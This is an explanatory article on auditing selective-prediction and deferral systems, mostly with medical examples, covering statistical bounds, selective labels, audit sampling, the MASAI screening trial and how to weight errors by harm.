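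A buyer may doubt a vendor's claim that some threshold automates at least 90% of cases with an error rate of at most 10%. Finding one threshold that fails does not refute the claim, because the vendor can propose another. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (Cieślak and Czyżewski, 2026) recommends testing every permitted threshold and rejecting the claim only if all of them fail. This needs no correction for multiple testing, because if the claim is true, at least one threshold meets the standard, and the audit can wrongly reject the claim only if that threshold fails its test.

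The vendor's freedom to choose a rule still makes the claim harder to refute, because the rule that looks best on the audit data tends to look better than it is. The audit therefore needs more labelled cases. When Cieślak and Czyżewski let the vendor combine up to four ranges of scores, the number of extra cases needed was 4.4 times smaller for a claim of 90% coverage than for one of 50%. An audit with too few cases will often fail to reject a false claim, so failing to reject a claim does not show that it is true.

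### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, another method from Angelopoulos's team, limits the loss only on average. Zhou and Wang group it with methods whose limits hold with high probability, but its basic guarantee is weaker.

The method requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises. Joint risk meets this condition, but selective risk does not. Suppose the hospital wants a joint risk of at most 1.4% and has 1,000 labelled scans, drawn this time from all its scans, including those it would defer. It chooses the lowest threshold at which

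(automated errors + 1) / (1,000 + 1) ≤ 1.4%

which allows 13 errors. The added 1 covers the possibility that the next scan is also an error. Together with that scan, there are at most 14 automated errors among 1,001 scans. If the scans come in random order from the same source, the next one is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so its chance of being an automated error is at most 14/1,001, or 1.4%. (The threshold depends slightly on which scan comes last, but that can only make it stricter.)

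The 1.4% is an average over all the samples of 1,000 that the hospital might have drawn. With the sample it drew, the true joint risk could be 1.1% or 1.7%. If the hospital had fixed the threshold in advance and found 13 errors, the binomial bound would be about 2.1%. An operator who launches one system with one threshold will usually want that stronger guarantee.

### False discovery rate control and StratCP

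The false discovery rate is the expected share of errors among the cases a system selects. It is also an average, but only over the selected cases. *Toward reliable false discovery rate control in classification problems under distribution shift* considers it suitable when a false positive does much more harm than a missed case.

Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes StratCP, a Harvard group's method for deciding which patients a medical model may diagnose without further tests or expert review. For each patient, StratCP calculates a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of labelled past patients for whom the same diagnosis was wrong despite an equal or higher score. It then selects as many patients as the error budget allows. A standard procedure for this, Benjamini–Hochberg, would rank 100 patients from lowest to highest p-value and select the first k, where k is the largest number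 for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/100.

With a 5% error budget, StratCP was wrong on 4.6% of the brain tumours it identified as having a mutation in the IDH gene. Standard conformal prediction, which controls errors across all patients, was wrong on 9.6% of the patients it selected. In a test with 39 eye conditions, both methods stayed within the budget, but StratCP selected about 119 patients on average, compared with about 98 for the standard method.

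A method can have a low false discovery rate even when half of its automated decisions are wrong. For example, it might select no cases in nine batches out of ten and get half its decisions wrong in the tenth. The error share counts as zero when no cases are selected, so the false discovery rate is 0.1 × 50%, or 5%, and the method meets a 5% limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee avoids this by limiting expected errors divided by expected automated cases, which is 50% in this example. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) calls this ratio the marginal false labelling rate. Judging a false discovery rate therefore requires knowing how many cases the system selected and how much that number varied.

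For the patients it defers, StratCP gives a set of possible diagnoses that should include the right one 95% of the time. Deferred patients are harder to diagnose than average, so StratCP decides how large to make these sets using only past patients it would also have deferred. An expert still has to choose from the set, and the 95% guarantee does not cover that choice.

| Method | What it limits | Which cases | Kind of promise |
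|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial bound, threshold chosen beforehand | Selective risk | Automated | Holds with a chosen probability |
| Geifman and El-Yaniv's search | Selective risk | Automated | Holds with a chosen probability |
| Learn then Test, applied to accuracy | Selective risk | Automated | Holds with a chosen probability |
| Conformal risk control, applied to automated errors | Joint risk | All | Average |
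| StratCP, selected patients | False discovery rate | Automated | Average |
| StratCP, deferred patients | Sets that omit the right diagnosis | Deferred | Average |

### READY: qualifying the whole system

None of these guarantees covers the expert's decisions. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to bound the reliability of the model and the reviewer together. READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), a framework that Scale AI released in September 2026, defines reliability as the share of cases that end in a correct decision, whoever made it, which equals one minus system risk.

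Researchers tested 16 AI agents, models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps, on the 750 cases in CliniCARE-Bench. Each case pairs a patient record with a question. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each agent, then tested that threshold unchanged on the other 375. An agent qualified if the 95% lower bound on its reliability reached the target, 76% in the main comparison.

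They aimed 5 percentage points above the target when choosing each threshold, because the one that looks best may do so partly by luck. Across all the agents and targets they tried, 95% of the thresholds qualified with this margin and only 46% without it.

The table shows five of the agents. Chatrath and colleagues do not list the error rates among accepted verdicts, but these can be calculated from their other figures.

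| Agent | Accuracy alone | Sent to review | Errors among accepted verdicts | Lower bound on reliability | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 16% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 22% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 28% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 25% | 72.5% | Cannot qualify |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | None accepted | 90.0% | 76.0% |

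Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on the first half of the cases, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review to qualify. Chatrath and colleagues say this is because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Coarse confidence scores can also contribute to such gaps, because an agent that states only a few different values allows only a few possible thresholds. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen ranked its verdicts better, yet Qwen needed 61.9% review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax.

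GLM-5.2 had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, just above the 76% target, but its lower bound fell below the target. So few of its cases went to review that even a perfect reviewer could not have raised the bound enough. Gemini-3.1-Pro qualified only when a person reviewed every case.

No clinician reviewed the deferred cases. The calculation assumes that a reviewer decides each of them correctly with a probability of 90%, however hard the case is. Sonnet 5's estimated reliability is therefore

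0.704 × 83.7% + 0.296 × 90% = 85.6%

and only the 83.7% comes from observed decisions. The lower bound allows for sampling error in that figure but treats the 90% as certain.

The last column of the table shows how accurate reviewers must be for each agent to qualify at its frozen threshold. Sonnet 5 has a wide margin. GPT-5.4 would narrowly fail if reviewers were right 80% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Luna would fail at 88%. Chatrath and colleagues also chose new thresholds assuming reviewers were right 80% of the time. Sonnet 5 then had to send 41.6% of cases to review and GPT-5.4 had to send 68.8%, while nine of the 16 agents could qualify only by sending every case.

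Reviewers may well be less than 90% accurate, since deferred cases are often harder than average. A hospital should replace the 90% assumption with its own reviewers' measured accuracy on deferred cases, or a lower bound on it.

The column for errors among accepted verdicts matters most for residual harm. GPT-5.6-Luna qualified even though more than a quarter of its accepted verdicts, which nobody would review, were wrong. Reliability, like system risk, can look acceptable when this error rate is high, so an operator worried about automated errors needs a separate bound on the error rate itself, called selective risk. For Sonnet 5, the same 375 cases give an upper bound on selective risk of about 20%.

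The 95% confidence also applies to only one agent at a time. A hospital that compared all 16 on the held-out cases and bought the best would make the same mistake as one that used those cases to choose the best of many thresholds. It should correct for 16 comparisons or test the chosen agent on new cases.

### Case mix, labels, subgroups and severity

All of these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of cases that differed in how often errors occurred and how easy they were to detect. They allowed a 10% chance of exceeding the error limit. The Clopper–Pearson method exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials when they set the threshold using cases from all six groups, but in 11% to 30% when they set it using three groups and tested it on the other three.

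With an error limit of 10%, setting a threshold for each known group and using the strictest reduced failures from 27% of trials to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. The method still gave no formal guarantee for new groups. A hospital that buys a new scanner or begins to serve a different population therefore needs new labelled cases, as well as audits after launch to detect unexpected changes.

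A bound can also hold on average while one subgroup has a much higher error rate. Zhou and Wang tested a detector of AI-generated images with a limit of 20%. At the shared threshold, fake images made up 0% to 2% of the accepted images for two of the image generators, but 23% to 30% for two others. Setting a bound for each subgroup requires enough labelled cases from each.

Wrong labels can make the bound wrong. If the hospital's reference standard missed 10 of the model's errors in the invented sample of 1,000, the model made 30 errors rather than the 20 observed. Its error rate in the sample was then 3.0%, already above the 2.9% bound. Adding cases with the same labelling fault would only bring the bound closer to the wrong rate. The definition of a correct decision also matters. When Chatrath and colleagues also required an agent to follow an acceptable process, Sonnet 5's required review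 rate rose from 29.6% to 41.6%.

A bound on the number of errors counts a missed tumour and a needless recall equally. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) compared methods that give a set of possible diagnoses and then choose an action. In its COVID-19 test, the sets from several methods included the correct diagnosis about 95% of the time, but the methods' rates of severe errors ranged from 0.56% to 5.10%.

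An operator can instead include severity in the loss before calculating the bound, or use a tail-risk measure, which is based on the worst outcomes. Limiting severe errors may increase other losses. In the same COVID-19 test, conformal risk control had a severe-error rate of 0.30%, compared with 4.46% for choosing the action with the lowest expected loss, but its average loss was about 3.5 times as high.

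## Finding errors in decisions no one reviews

Before launch, the hospital in the invented example could test its model on past scans with known diagnoses. After launch, it gets new diagnoses mainly for the 3,000 deferred scans, because experts read those and order more tests when they see something suspicious. For the 7,000 automated scans, the hospital usually has only the model's decision and no independent label (a diagnosis someone made without relying on the model).

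The errors that stay hidden tend to be the serious ones. Suppose 100 of the model's 140 automated errors are false alarms and 40 are missed diseases. A patient with a false alarm comes back for more tests, which usually show that nothing is wrong. A patient with a missed disease gets a letter saying the scan is clear, and no test follows. The hospital would discover most of the false alarms, but it would discover almost none of the missed diseases until those patients fell ill.

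### Labels that depend on the decision

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Whether anyone learns the correct answer depends on an earlier decision, so the cases with known answers are not a random sample. A lender, for instance, finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from diagnostic testing, child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation, as well as credit.

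Verification bias, the medical form of the problem, distorts a test's measured accuracy when only some patients get the definitive test. If the hospital does biopsies only on patients it recalls, every cancer it confirms is one the system caught. The system's measured sensitivity is then 100%, however many cancers it missed.

Estimates of the model's errors can be badly wrong if they rely on labelled patients and assume that similar patients without labels have similar results. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show this in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, a study of models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) for signs of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm the diagnosis with an invasive test of the heart's arteries, which only some patients have.

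Three models were trained on the tested patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass within 10 days. Among those patients, the models' AUROC was between 0.740 and 0.770, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the untested patients, Schubert and colleagues checked the predictions against major cardiovascular events in the next 30 days. The AUROC was between 0.381 and 0.478, so patients who had an event tended to have lower scores than those who did not.

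For example, in an invented group of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs, 50 have a form of the disease that an ECG cannot detect. Doctors use symptoms and blood tests to decide whom to test for the disease, and they test 40 of these 50 patients and 95 of the other 950. The disease is present in 40 of the 135 tested patients (30%) but only 10 of the 865 untested ones (1.2%). A model trained on the tested patients learns to associate a normal ECG with high risk, which is wrong for the untested patients.

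Schubert and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation where scores exactly matched the risk among tested patients, so a more accurate model would not solve the problem. Training on forms of the disease that show on an ECG helped, with an AUROC of 0.680 to 0.709. The comparison between tested and untested patients is imperfect because it uses different outcomes for the two groups. Some missed cases never lead to a cardiovascular event, and some events have other causes.

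### Complaints and appeals

Complaints are the easiest way to find automated errors, but they miss many of them. To complain, a person has to know about the decision, suspect that it is wrong, and have the time and confidence to challenge it. A patient whose disease was missed has no reason to suspect an error. Benefit claimants may appeal a wrongful refusal but probably won't report a payment they shouldn't have received. On a social media platform, the author of a deleted post has a reason to appeal, while harmful posts that stay up are found only if someone reports them.

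Suppose an agency's model wrongly refuses 100 claims. If 40 of the claimants suspect a mistake, 15 of them appeal and the agency upholds 9 of the appeals, it records only 9 of the 100 errors. The share of appeals that succeed is also a poor estimate of the error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. Complaints may fall because the form has become harder to find, even if the model makes just as many errors.

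Upheld complaints still give a minimum count of errors, and they can reveal a type of error the operator had not thought to look for.

### A random blind audit

The most direct remedy is to have experts read a random sample of the scans the model decided. The readers should not know what the model decided, or even that it decided the scan, because its answer may influence theirs. To keep the audit blind, the hospital can mix these scans with the deferred ones that experts already read.

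A random sample of 300 of the 7,000 automated scans would contain about 6 of the 140 errors. If the hospital finds 6, it estimates an error rate of 2.0%, or 140 errors, with a 95% interval of about 50 to 300 errors.

The sample says even less about the missed diseases. It would contain fewer than two of the 40 on average, and the chance that it contains none is about

(1 − 300/7,000)⁴⁰ = 17%

A hospital that audits 300 scans and finds no missed disease can rule out only a total above about 70 missed cases, using a 95% binomial bound. If 40 cases were missed, it would need to audit about 500 scans to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

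Experts also make mistakes, so the number of times they disagree with the model is not a reliable count of its errors. In the running example, experts would misread 150 of the automated scans. If none of these are among the 140 that the model misreads, a single expert reading every scan would disagree with the model 290 times, about twice the model's true number of errors. If the 150 include all 140 of the model's errors, the expert would disagree only 10 times, and the model would be right each time. An audit therefore needs a better reference standard than one reader, such as a panel, further tests or later diagnoses. Checking only the disagreements would miss errors that the model and the reader share.

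### A stratified audit

An auditor can find more errors with the same number of readings by sampling more heavily where errors are likely. In a stratified audit, the hospital divides the automated scans into groups and samples each at its own rate. Here it reads 200 of the 1,000 scans nearest the threshold and 100 of the other 6,000.

| Invented example | Scans | Sampled | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors |
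|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest the threshold | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 16 | 80 |
| Other automated scans | 6,000 | 100 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| All automated scans | 7,000 | 300 | | 17 | 140 |

Each sampled scan's weight is the number of scans it represents, which is one divided by its chance of selection. Statisticians call this Horvitz–Thompson weighting. Without the weights, the hospital would divide 17 by 300 and report an error rate of 5.7%, which implies nearly 400 errors. The correct estimate is 16 × 5 + 1 × 60 = 140 errors, or 2.0%.

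A single scan in the sample accounts for 60 of the 140 estimated errors. The estimate would have been 80 if the sample had missed that scan, and 200 if it had included one more like it. Even if the decisions on 1% of the 6,000 scans are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain no errors about 37% of the time. The 95% interval for the number of errors in that group alone runs from about 2 to 330.

This design finds nearly three times as many errors as a simple random sample of 300, but it estimates the total slightly less precisely. If the true numbers are 80 and 60, its standard error is about 62 errors, compared with 55 for the simple sample. Reading 100 scans near the threshold and 200 of the others would reduce the standard error to 49, because most of the uncertainty comes from the larger group. Sampling heavily near the threshold is a good way to collect examples of errors or decide whether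 to move the threshold. To estimate the total, the hospital should use more of its readings on the confident decisions.

### Sending a random share to experts

An audit usually takes place after the decision has taken effect. With random routing, the system instead sends a small random share of the scans above the threshold to experts, who make the decisions. The model still makes a prediction for each of these scans, but the hospital records it without acting on it.

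At a rate of 5%, experts would receive 350 of the 7,000 scans. If the hospital also establishes the correct diagnoses, it would learn how often the model and the experts are each wrong on such scans. It needs the experts' error rate to estimate the 150 errors they would make on all 7,000. It could then see which of the model's errors the experts had avoided and estimate counterfactual harm. One round would contain only about 7 model errors. Ten rounds would contain about 70, which would narrow the 95% interval for the model's error rate to between 1.6% and 2.5%.

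The lottery also creates conditions that many statistical corrections must assume. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes two assumptions to get a single estimate from selective labels. Among cases with the same recorded information, labels must be missing at random, and every kind of case must have some minimum chance of being labeled. Ordinary deferral breaks the second condition because a scan above the threshold has no chance of reaching an expert. Without labels for the 7,000 automated scans, the hospital could be certain only that its system risk lies between 4.5%, if the model got them all right, and 74.5%, if it got them all wrong.

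*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) offers a different way to handle cases with almost no chance of a label. If people consistently make the same decision about a type of case, the method treats that decision as correct. This may be reasonable when the people are skilled. But applying the same idea to a model's confident decisions would mean assuming that the automated error rate is zero.

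Choe's team has a method for evaluating models that abstain, which requires the model to abstain partly at random. In response, Palomba and colleagues call random deferral impractical and unethical. The ethical objection is strong if chance can deprive a patient of an expert, but the random routing described here only adds expert readings. In the running example, experts would make about 7.5 errors on the 350 scans and the model about 7, so patients lose very little on average. The main drawback is about 12% more work for the experts.

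### Delayed outcomes and the MASAI trial

Some missed diseases are diagnosed later, when patients develop symptoms. A hospital can count them by linking its scans to later diagnoses. Breast screening has a standard measure of this kind, the interval cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines it as a primary breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last scheduled screening.

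Their paper gives the final results of MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI-supported screening, for almost 106,000 women. The numbers of interval cancers in the table come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and the detection rates from a review by Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*

| MASAI | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
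| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers detected at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers set out to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI support, and the result meets that test. The trial did not establish a reduction, despite Lund University's headline of "fewer missed cancer cases", because the data are also compatible with an increase of up to 18%.

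A radiologist read every exam in MASAI, so a radiologist also failed to detect the interval cancers in the AI-supported group. The trial is good evidence about replacing some second readings, which reduced the reading workload by 44%, but not about systems that clear exams without a radiologist. In the studies of such systems that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the software removed 20% to 70% of exams from human reading. To look for errors in those decisions, researchers would count the interval cancers among the removed exams.

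Sánchez also describes a trial of real automation, in which software checked 900 people with diabetes for eye disease and no specialist reviewed its results. The software detected 87.2% of cases, so it missed about one in eight. Calculating these figures requires the true diagnoses of people the software cleared, which a clinic would not normally have.

Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of errors. Sensitivity in MASAI is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published percentages imply that screening detected about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI support. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared after the two years of follow-up, so a two-year count can leave out slow-growing cancers that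 screening missed. Others might never have caused harm. As Sánchez points out, MASAI measured neither this kind of overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

A count of interval cancers can also include cancers that no reader could have seen. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs in 37 (31.1%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82. Some mammograms show only minimal signs, and Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, put these in a middle category when they reviewed 429 cases from southern Sweden. An operator should report both the total and the number with visible signs, because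 an expert reading would not have prevented the harm from a cancer that was invisible on the scan.

Follow-up is also slow. If the hospital handles 10,000 scans a year and waits two years for outcomes, it will automate another 14,000 decisions before the first year's results are complete. It should calculate the rate only from patients with the full two years of follow-up, since recent patients have had less time to develop symptoms.

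### Measuring the effect of deferral

The methods above estimate how often automated decisions are wrong. An operator may also want to know whether deferring cases to experts improves decisions. Palomba and colleagues treat this as a question of cause and effect. For each case, they compare the outcome if the model decides with the outcome if the expert decides. The effect of deferral is +1 if the expert would be right and the model wrong, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise.

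They distinguish two scenarios, according to which predictions are available:

- **The model's predictions are available for every case, and the expert's only for deferred ones.** This applies when a platform adds human review to automated moderation and its own developers evaluate the change. They can calculate the effect on each deferred case and average it.
- **The model's predictions are available only for automated cases, and the expert's only for deferred ones.** This applies to an external audit if the owner won't disclose the model's predictions on deferred cases. It also applies when a hospital asks what changed when a model took over some of its doctors' decisions, because the doctors' answers on those cases do not exist.

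When the model's predictions are available for every case, the average effect on deferred cases is the experts' accuracy on those cases minus the model's. In the running example, this difference is 7 percentage points. Because 30% of cases are deferred, overall accuracy is 2.1 points higher than with the model alone. An auditor who knows only the two overall accuracies and the deferral rate can recover the 7 points by dividing 2.1 by 0.30.

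#### Comparing cases at the threshold

When each case has only one prediction, Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity design. Scans just above and just below the threshold should be almost equally difficult, but the model decides one group and experts decide the other. The analyst fits a line to the model's accuracy on one side and another to the experts' accuracy on the other side, and extends both to the threshold. The gap between them there is the effect of deferral:

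effect at the threshold = expert accuracy at the threshold − model accuracy at the threshold

If, hypothetically, the experts' line meets the threshold at 93% accuracy and the model's at 90%, deferral improves accuracy by 3 percentage points for scans at that score. The hospital should then consider deferring slightly more scans. If the model were more accurate at the threshold, the hospital should consider automating more. The two accuracies should be nearly equal at the threshold that gives the highest system accuracy.

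The method assumes that if the model decided the cases on both sides of the threshold, its accuracy would not jump there, and that the same is true of the experts. Experts could break this assumption by taking extra care over deferred cases. Palomba and colleagues recommend looking for effects at false thresholds, where there should be none, and checking whether an unusual number of cases falls on one side of the real threshold.

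Regression discontinuity compensates for missing predictions, but the analyst still needs correct diagnoses on both sides of the threshold. For automated scans, the hospital would have to get these diagnoses from an audit or follow-up. The result also does not apply to scans far above the threshold, where the most confident errors are.

#### Five datasets and seven systems

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral systems on one synthetic and four real datasets, at coverages from 10% to 90%. One system used selective prediction, and the other six also learned from experts' decisions. The table gives the experts' advantage on the deferred cases for the most accurate system on each dataset.

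| Dataset | Cases | Coverage | Experts' advantage on deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 50,000 | 90% | About 40 points |
| Photographs in ten classes | 10,000 | 90% | About 27 points |
| Hate speech | 25,000 | 90% | 29.5 points |
| Chest X-rays | 4,400 | 80% | 20.9 points |
| Galaxy images | 10,000 | 90% | 9.6 points, not significant |

The first two figures are rounded because the paper's text and tables differ slightly. All but the galaxy result remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

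Learning from the experts' decisions helped much more on the synthetic data than on the real data. The researchers had built the synthetic cases so that experts were better on some and the model on others. On these cases, the best system was 90.0% accurate and selective prediction was 82.5% accurate. On the real data (photographs, hate speech and galaxies), selective prediction came within 0.2 points of the best result. An operator with few records of expert decisions may therefore lose little by starting with selective prediction, which is simpler.

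The regression discontinuity estimates were as expected on the synthetic data. The effect at the threshold was −35.6 points at 20% coverage and +48.5 points at 60%, and it was not significant at 40% or 50%, where the system was most accurate. On the real data most estimates were not significant, partly because the test sets were small. A hate speech system did show a significant gain of 34.8 points at 90% coverage. Some galaxy results were also significant, but so were some effects at false thresholds. Many of the galaxy images had nearly the same score, so a tiny change in score could mean a large change in accuracy.

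#### Results by sex

Palomba and colleagues also calculated the effect of deferral on chest X-rays separately for men and women. For men it was significant at coverages above 30% and reached 26.2 points at 80%. For women the effects were positive but smaller, and none differed significantly from zero. They conclude that deferral benefits male patients but not female ones.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The test set had roughly 880 X-rays, so at 80% coverage the system deferred only about 175, split between the two sexes. With so few cases, a real benefit for women could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Showing that men benefit more requires a direct test of the difference between the two effects. The results justify running that test on more patients.

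### Monitoring a changing case mix

An audit result applies to the mix of cases at the time of the audit. Suppose the hospital's error rates stay at 8% for automated scans near the threshold and 1% for other automated scans, but the number near the threshold grows from 1,000 to 2,000 while the total stays at 7,000. The number of automated errors rises from 140 to 210, although the model is no worse on either kind of scan. The hospital can calculate this from its stratified audit without any new labels.

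The deferral rate can give an early warning without any labels. If the threshold is fixed and the true rate is 30%, the rate observed over 10,000 scans should fall between about 29% and 31%. A rate of 34% would mean that the patients, the scanners or the software had probably changed. The hospital can track the full distribution of confidence scores in the same way, along with patients' ages and referral sources.

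None of these checks will detect a model that makes more errors without becoming less confident. If a new scanner produces 1,000 of the automated scans and the model's error rate on them is 6% instead of 2%, the total rises to 180 errors while the deferral rate stays the same. A random audit of 300 scans would find about 8 errors on average instead of 6, a difference the hospital could not distinguish from chance. If all 300 scans came from the new scanner, the expected number would be 18 instead of 6. A hospital should therefore run a small random audit all the time and add a targeted one whenever it changes its equipment, referral rules or patient population.

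Software updates need the same checks. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the share barely changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. Testing the update only on cancers that radiologists had caught would therefore overstate the improvement. Before using an update, the hospital should run it on stored scans that include known interval cancers, and then set the threshold again.

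Frequent checks, like trying many thresholds, increase the chance of a misleading result. If each of twelve independent monthly checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Lowering the chance per check to about 0.4% keeps the yearly figure near 5%, but the hospital will then need larger audits to detect the same increase in errors.

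## Weighing the remaining errors by the harm they do

Of the 140 automated errors in the invented example, 40 are missed diseases and 100 are false alarms, but an error rate gives them all equal weight. Suppose that experts reading the same 7,000 scans would miss 15 diseases and raise 135 false alarms. The model makes fewer errors than the experts would (140 compared with 150), but it misses 25 more diseases.

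To compare the two, the hospital has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed disease. If that number is w, then

weighted harm = w × missed diseases + false alarms

At w = 20, the model's weighted harm is 40 × 20 + 100 = 900, and the experts' is 15 × 20 + 135 = 435. The two are equal when 40w + 100 = 15w + 135, which gives w = 1.4. If a missed disease is more than 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm, the model does more harm than the experts would.

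The hospital does better to send experts the scans on which a miss is most likely than to have them read all 7,000. Reading them all would avoid harm equal to 465 false alarms, or about 0.07 per scan, and the expert time spent on each scan may well be worth more than that.

### Thresholds for unequal costs

Write p for the probability that a scan shows disease. Suppose a miss counts as 20, a false alarm as 1 and a deferral as a fixed 0.5. The expected harm of each option is then:

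- clear the scan: 20p;
- flag it as diseased: 1 − p;
- defer it: 0.5.

Clearing is better than deferring if 20p is less than 0.5, so the system should clear scans with a disease probability p below 2.5%. Flagging is better than deferring if 1 − p is less than 0.5, so it should flag scans above 50%. It should defer everything in between. For a miss weight w and a deferral weight c, the two cut-offs are c/w and 1 − c. If deferral were impossible, the system would switch from clearing to flagging at 1/21, or 4.8%.

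A single confidence threshold cannot produce this rule. If the model gives a scan a 4% chance of disease, it is 96% confident that the patient is healthy, but an expert should still read the scan because clearing it automatically has an expected harm of 0.8. If the model gives a 60% chance of disease, it is only 60% confident, but the scan can be flagged automatically because the expected harm of doing so is 0.4.

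Suppose that 500 of the scans the model cleared had disease probabilities above 2.5%, averaging 5%. About 25 of the 40 missed diseases would be among them. Clearing these scans does 500 units of harm, while deferring them would do 250. If they are deferred, 15 misses and 100 false alarms remain among the 6,500 automated scans. Selective risk falls only from 2.0% to 1.8%, but the weighted harm of the automated decisions falls from 900 to 400.

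The rule works only if the model's low probabilities are accurate. Among 1,000 scans to which the model assigns a 2% probability of disease, about 20 should come from patients who have it. If 40 do, clearing each scan has an expected harm of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the hospital should have deferred them all. The hospital can detect this error only by following up patients it has cleared.

The cut-offs change if the price of deferral includes the expert's expected mistakes on each scan. Suppose that an expert's time counts as 0.2, and that experts miss 20% of diseases and recall 5% of healthy patients. Deferring a scan then has an expected harm of

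0.2 + 20 × 0.20p + 0.05 × (1 − p) = 0.25 + 3.95p

The system should now clear scans with a chance of disease below 1.6% and flag those above 15%. The upper cut-off drops a long way because an expert might miss a disease that is quite likely to be present. At a 30% chance of disease, deferral has an expected harm of 1.4, twice that of an immediate recall.

### Choosing and testing the weights

A hospital has to choose w, since no dataset contains the right value. It can ask patients how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed disease, ask clinicians to rate the consequences of each error, or infer w from existing practice. A clinic that recalls everyone with a disease probability above 3% acts as if a miss were about 32 times as bad as a false alarm, since 0.97/0.03 is about 32. But that implied weight may reflect how many appointments the clinic has rather than what anyone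 thinks about harm.

Because people will disagree about the weight, the hospital should repeat the calculation over a range of values and look for the point where its decision changes.

| Weight of a miss (invented example) | Model's harm | Experts' harm | Clear scans below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 150 | 50% |
| 1.4 | 156 | 156 | 36% |
| 5 | 300 | 210 | 10% |
| 20 | 900 | 435 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 2,100 | 885 | 1% |

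The experts do less harm at every weight above 1.4, so that comparison has the same result whether the hospital chooses 5 or 50. The hospital still has to choose a weight to set the threshold, which is ten times lower at 50 than at 5. The last column uses a fixed deferral penalty of 0.5, so the hospital should vary that too.

Weighting also magnifies sampling error. In a random audit of 300 of the 7,000 scans, each missed disease that the readers find represents about 23 in the full set. At a weight of 20, finding one more or one fewer changes the estimated harm by 467, as much as the difference between the model and the experts. A hospital should therefore report the number of misses and false alarms alongside the weighted total, with an interval for each.

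### Severity scales and the people who apply them

Many systems make more than two kinds of error, so evaluators sort errors into levels of severity and give each level a weight. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of medical advice in *First, do NOHARM*, using 100 real consultations between doctors and specialists, plus ten variants of each. For every case, three physicians rated possible actions on a nine-point scale. The rating determines whether recommending a bad action, or omitting a good one, could do mild, moderate or severe harm. The weights are 1, 8 and 24 respectively, so one severe error counts as much as three moderate or 24 mild ones.

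Physicians supplied the ratings, but Wu and colleagues chose the weights themselves. They searched a grid of possible weights for a region where small changes hardly affected the ranking of the AI systems, and took the lowest weights that met their target for stability. This is a sensible way to build a stable ranking, but it does not show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. A hospital should ask whether its own patients and clinicians would accept that ratio before using it to set a threshold.

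The severity level assigned to each error can matter as much as the weights. If a missed disease counts as severe and a false alarm as mild, the 1:8:24 scale gives the hypothetical model a total harm of 1,060, more than double the experts' 495. If false alarms lead to biopsies and count as moderate, the model's total is 1,760, only 22% higher than the experts' 1,440.

The main language models and clinical tools in the benchmark gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. These percentages do not predict how many patients would come to harm in a clinic, because the cases were specially chosen and most of the raters worked at academic medical centres. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians called it severe, and otherwise it received a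 lower rating.

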